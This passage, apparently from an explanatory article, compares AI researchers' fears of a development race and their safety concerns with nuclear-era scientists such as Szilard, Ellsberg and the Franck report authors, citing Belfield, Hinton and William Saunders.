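The best-developed comparison is in Haydn Belfield's 2022 essay about Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg, *Are you really in a race?* Szilard pressed for an American bomb because he feared a German one. Ellsberg helped plan for nuclear war in the 1950s because he believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it had only a handful. Both men learned too late that their rival was much weaker than they had thought. Belfield, who had earlier studied activism by AI workers, warned people in AI not to make the same mistake.

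AI staff share Szilard's fear that a rival will build the technology first, but they have more evidence about their competitors than he did. Szilard could only guess at what German physicists had built. Anyone can try an AI company's released models, though its unreleased ones are harder to judge.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, used to paraphrase J. Robert Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous. Oppenheimer had said that scientists go ahead with anything "technically sweet". Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023, after leaving Google, that he no longer gave this answer. The motive Oppenheimer described is much the same curiosity that Rotblat found among his colleagues at Los Alamos.

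William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI's safety staff in 2024, had asked himself whether the company was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. Apollo took large risks but had enough backup to bring a damaged spacecraft home, while the Titanic sailed with too few lifeboats. He left because he had come to think OpenAI was more like the Titanic. On his account, its staff lacked the protection that Apollo's engineers had built into their work, so they had less room to recover if managers ignored a warning.

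The experts who compared the July 2026 statement with nuclear arms control also said that AI staff have no way to check that every company has slowed down. Franck and colleagues faced the same problem in 1945 and wrote that "no paper agreement can be sufficient". They suggested that international inspectors ration uranium ore or account for every pound of it. No such system existed at the time, so they were asking their own government to hold back first and hope that others would agree to controls later.
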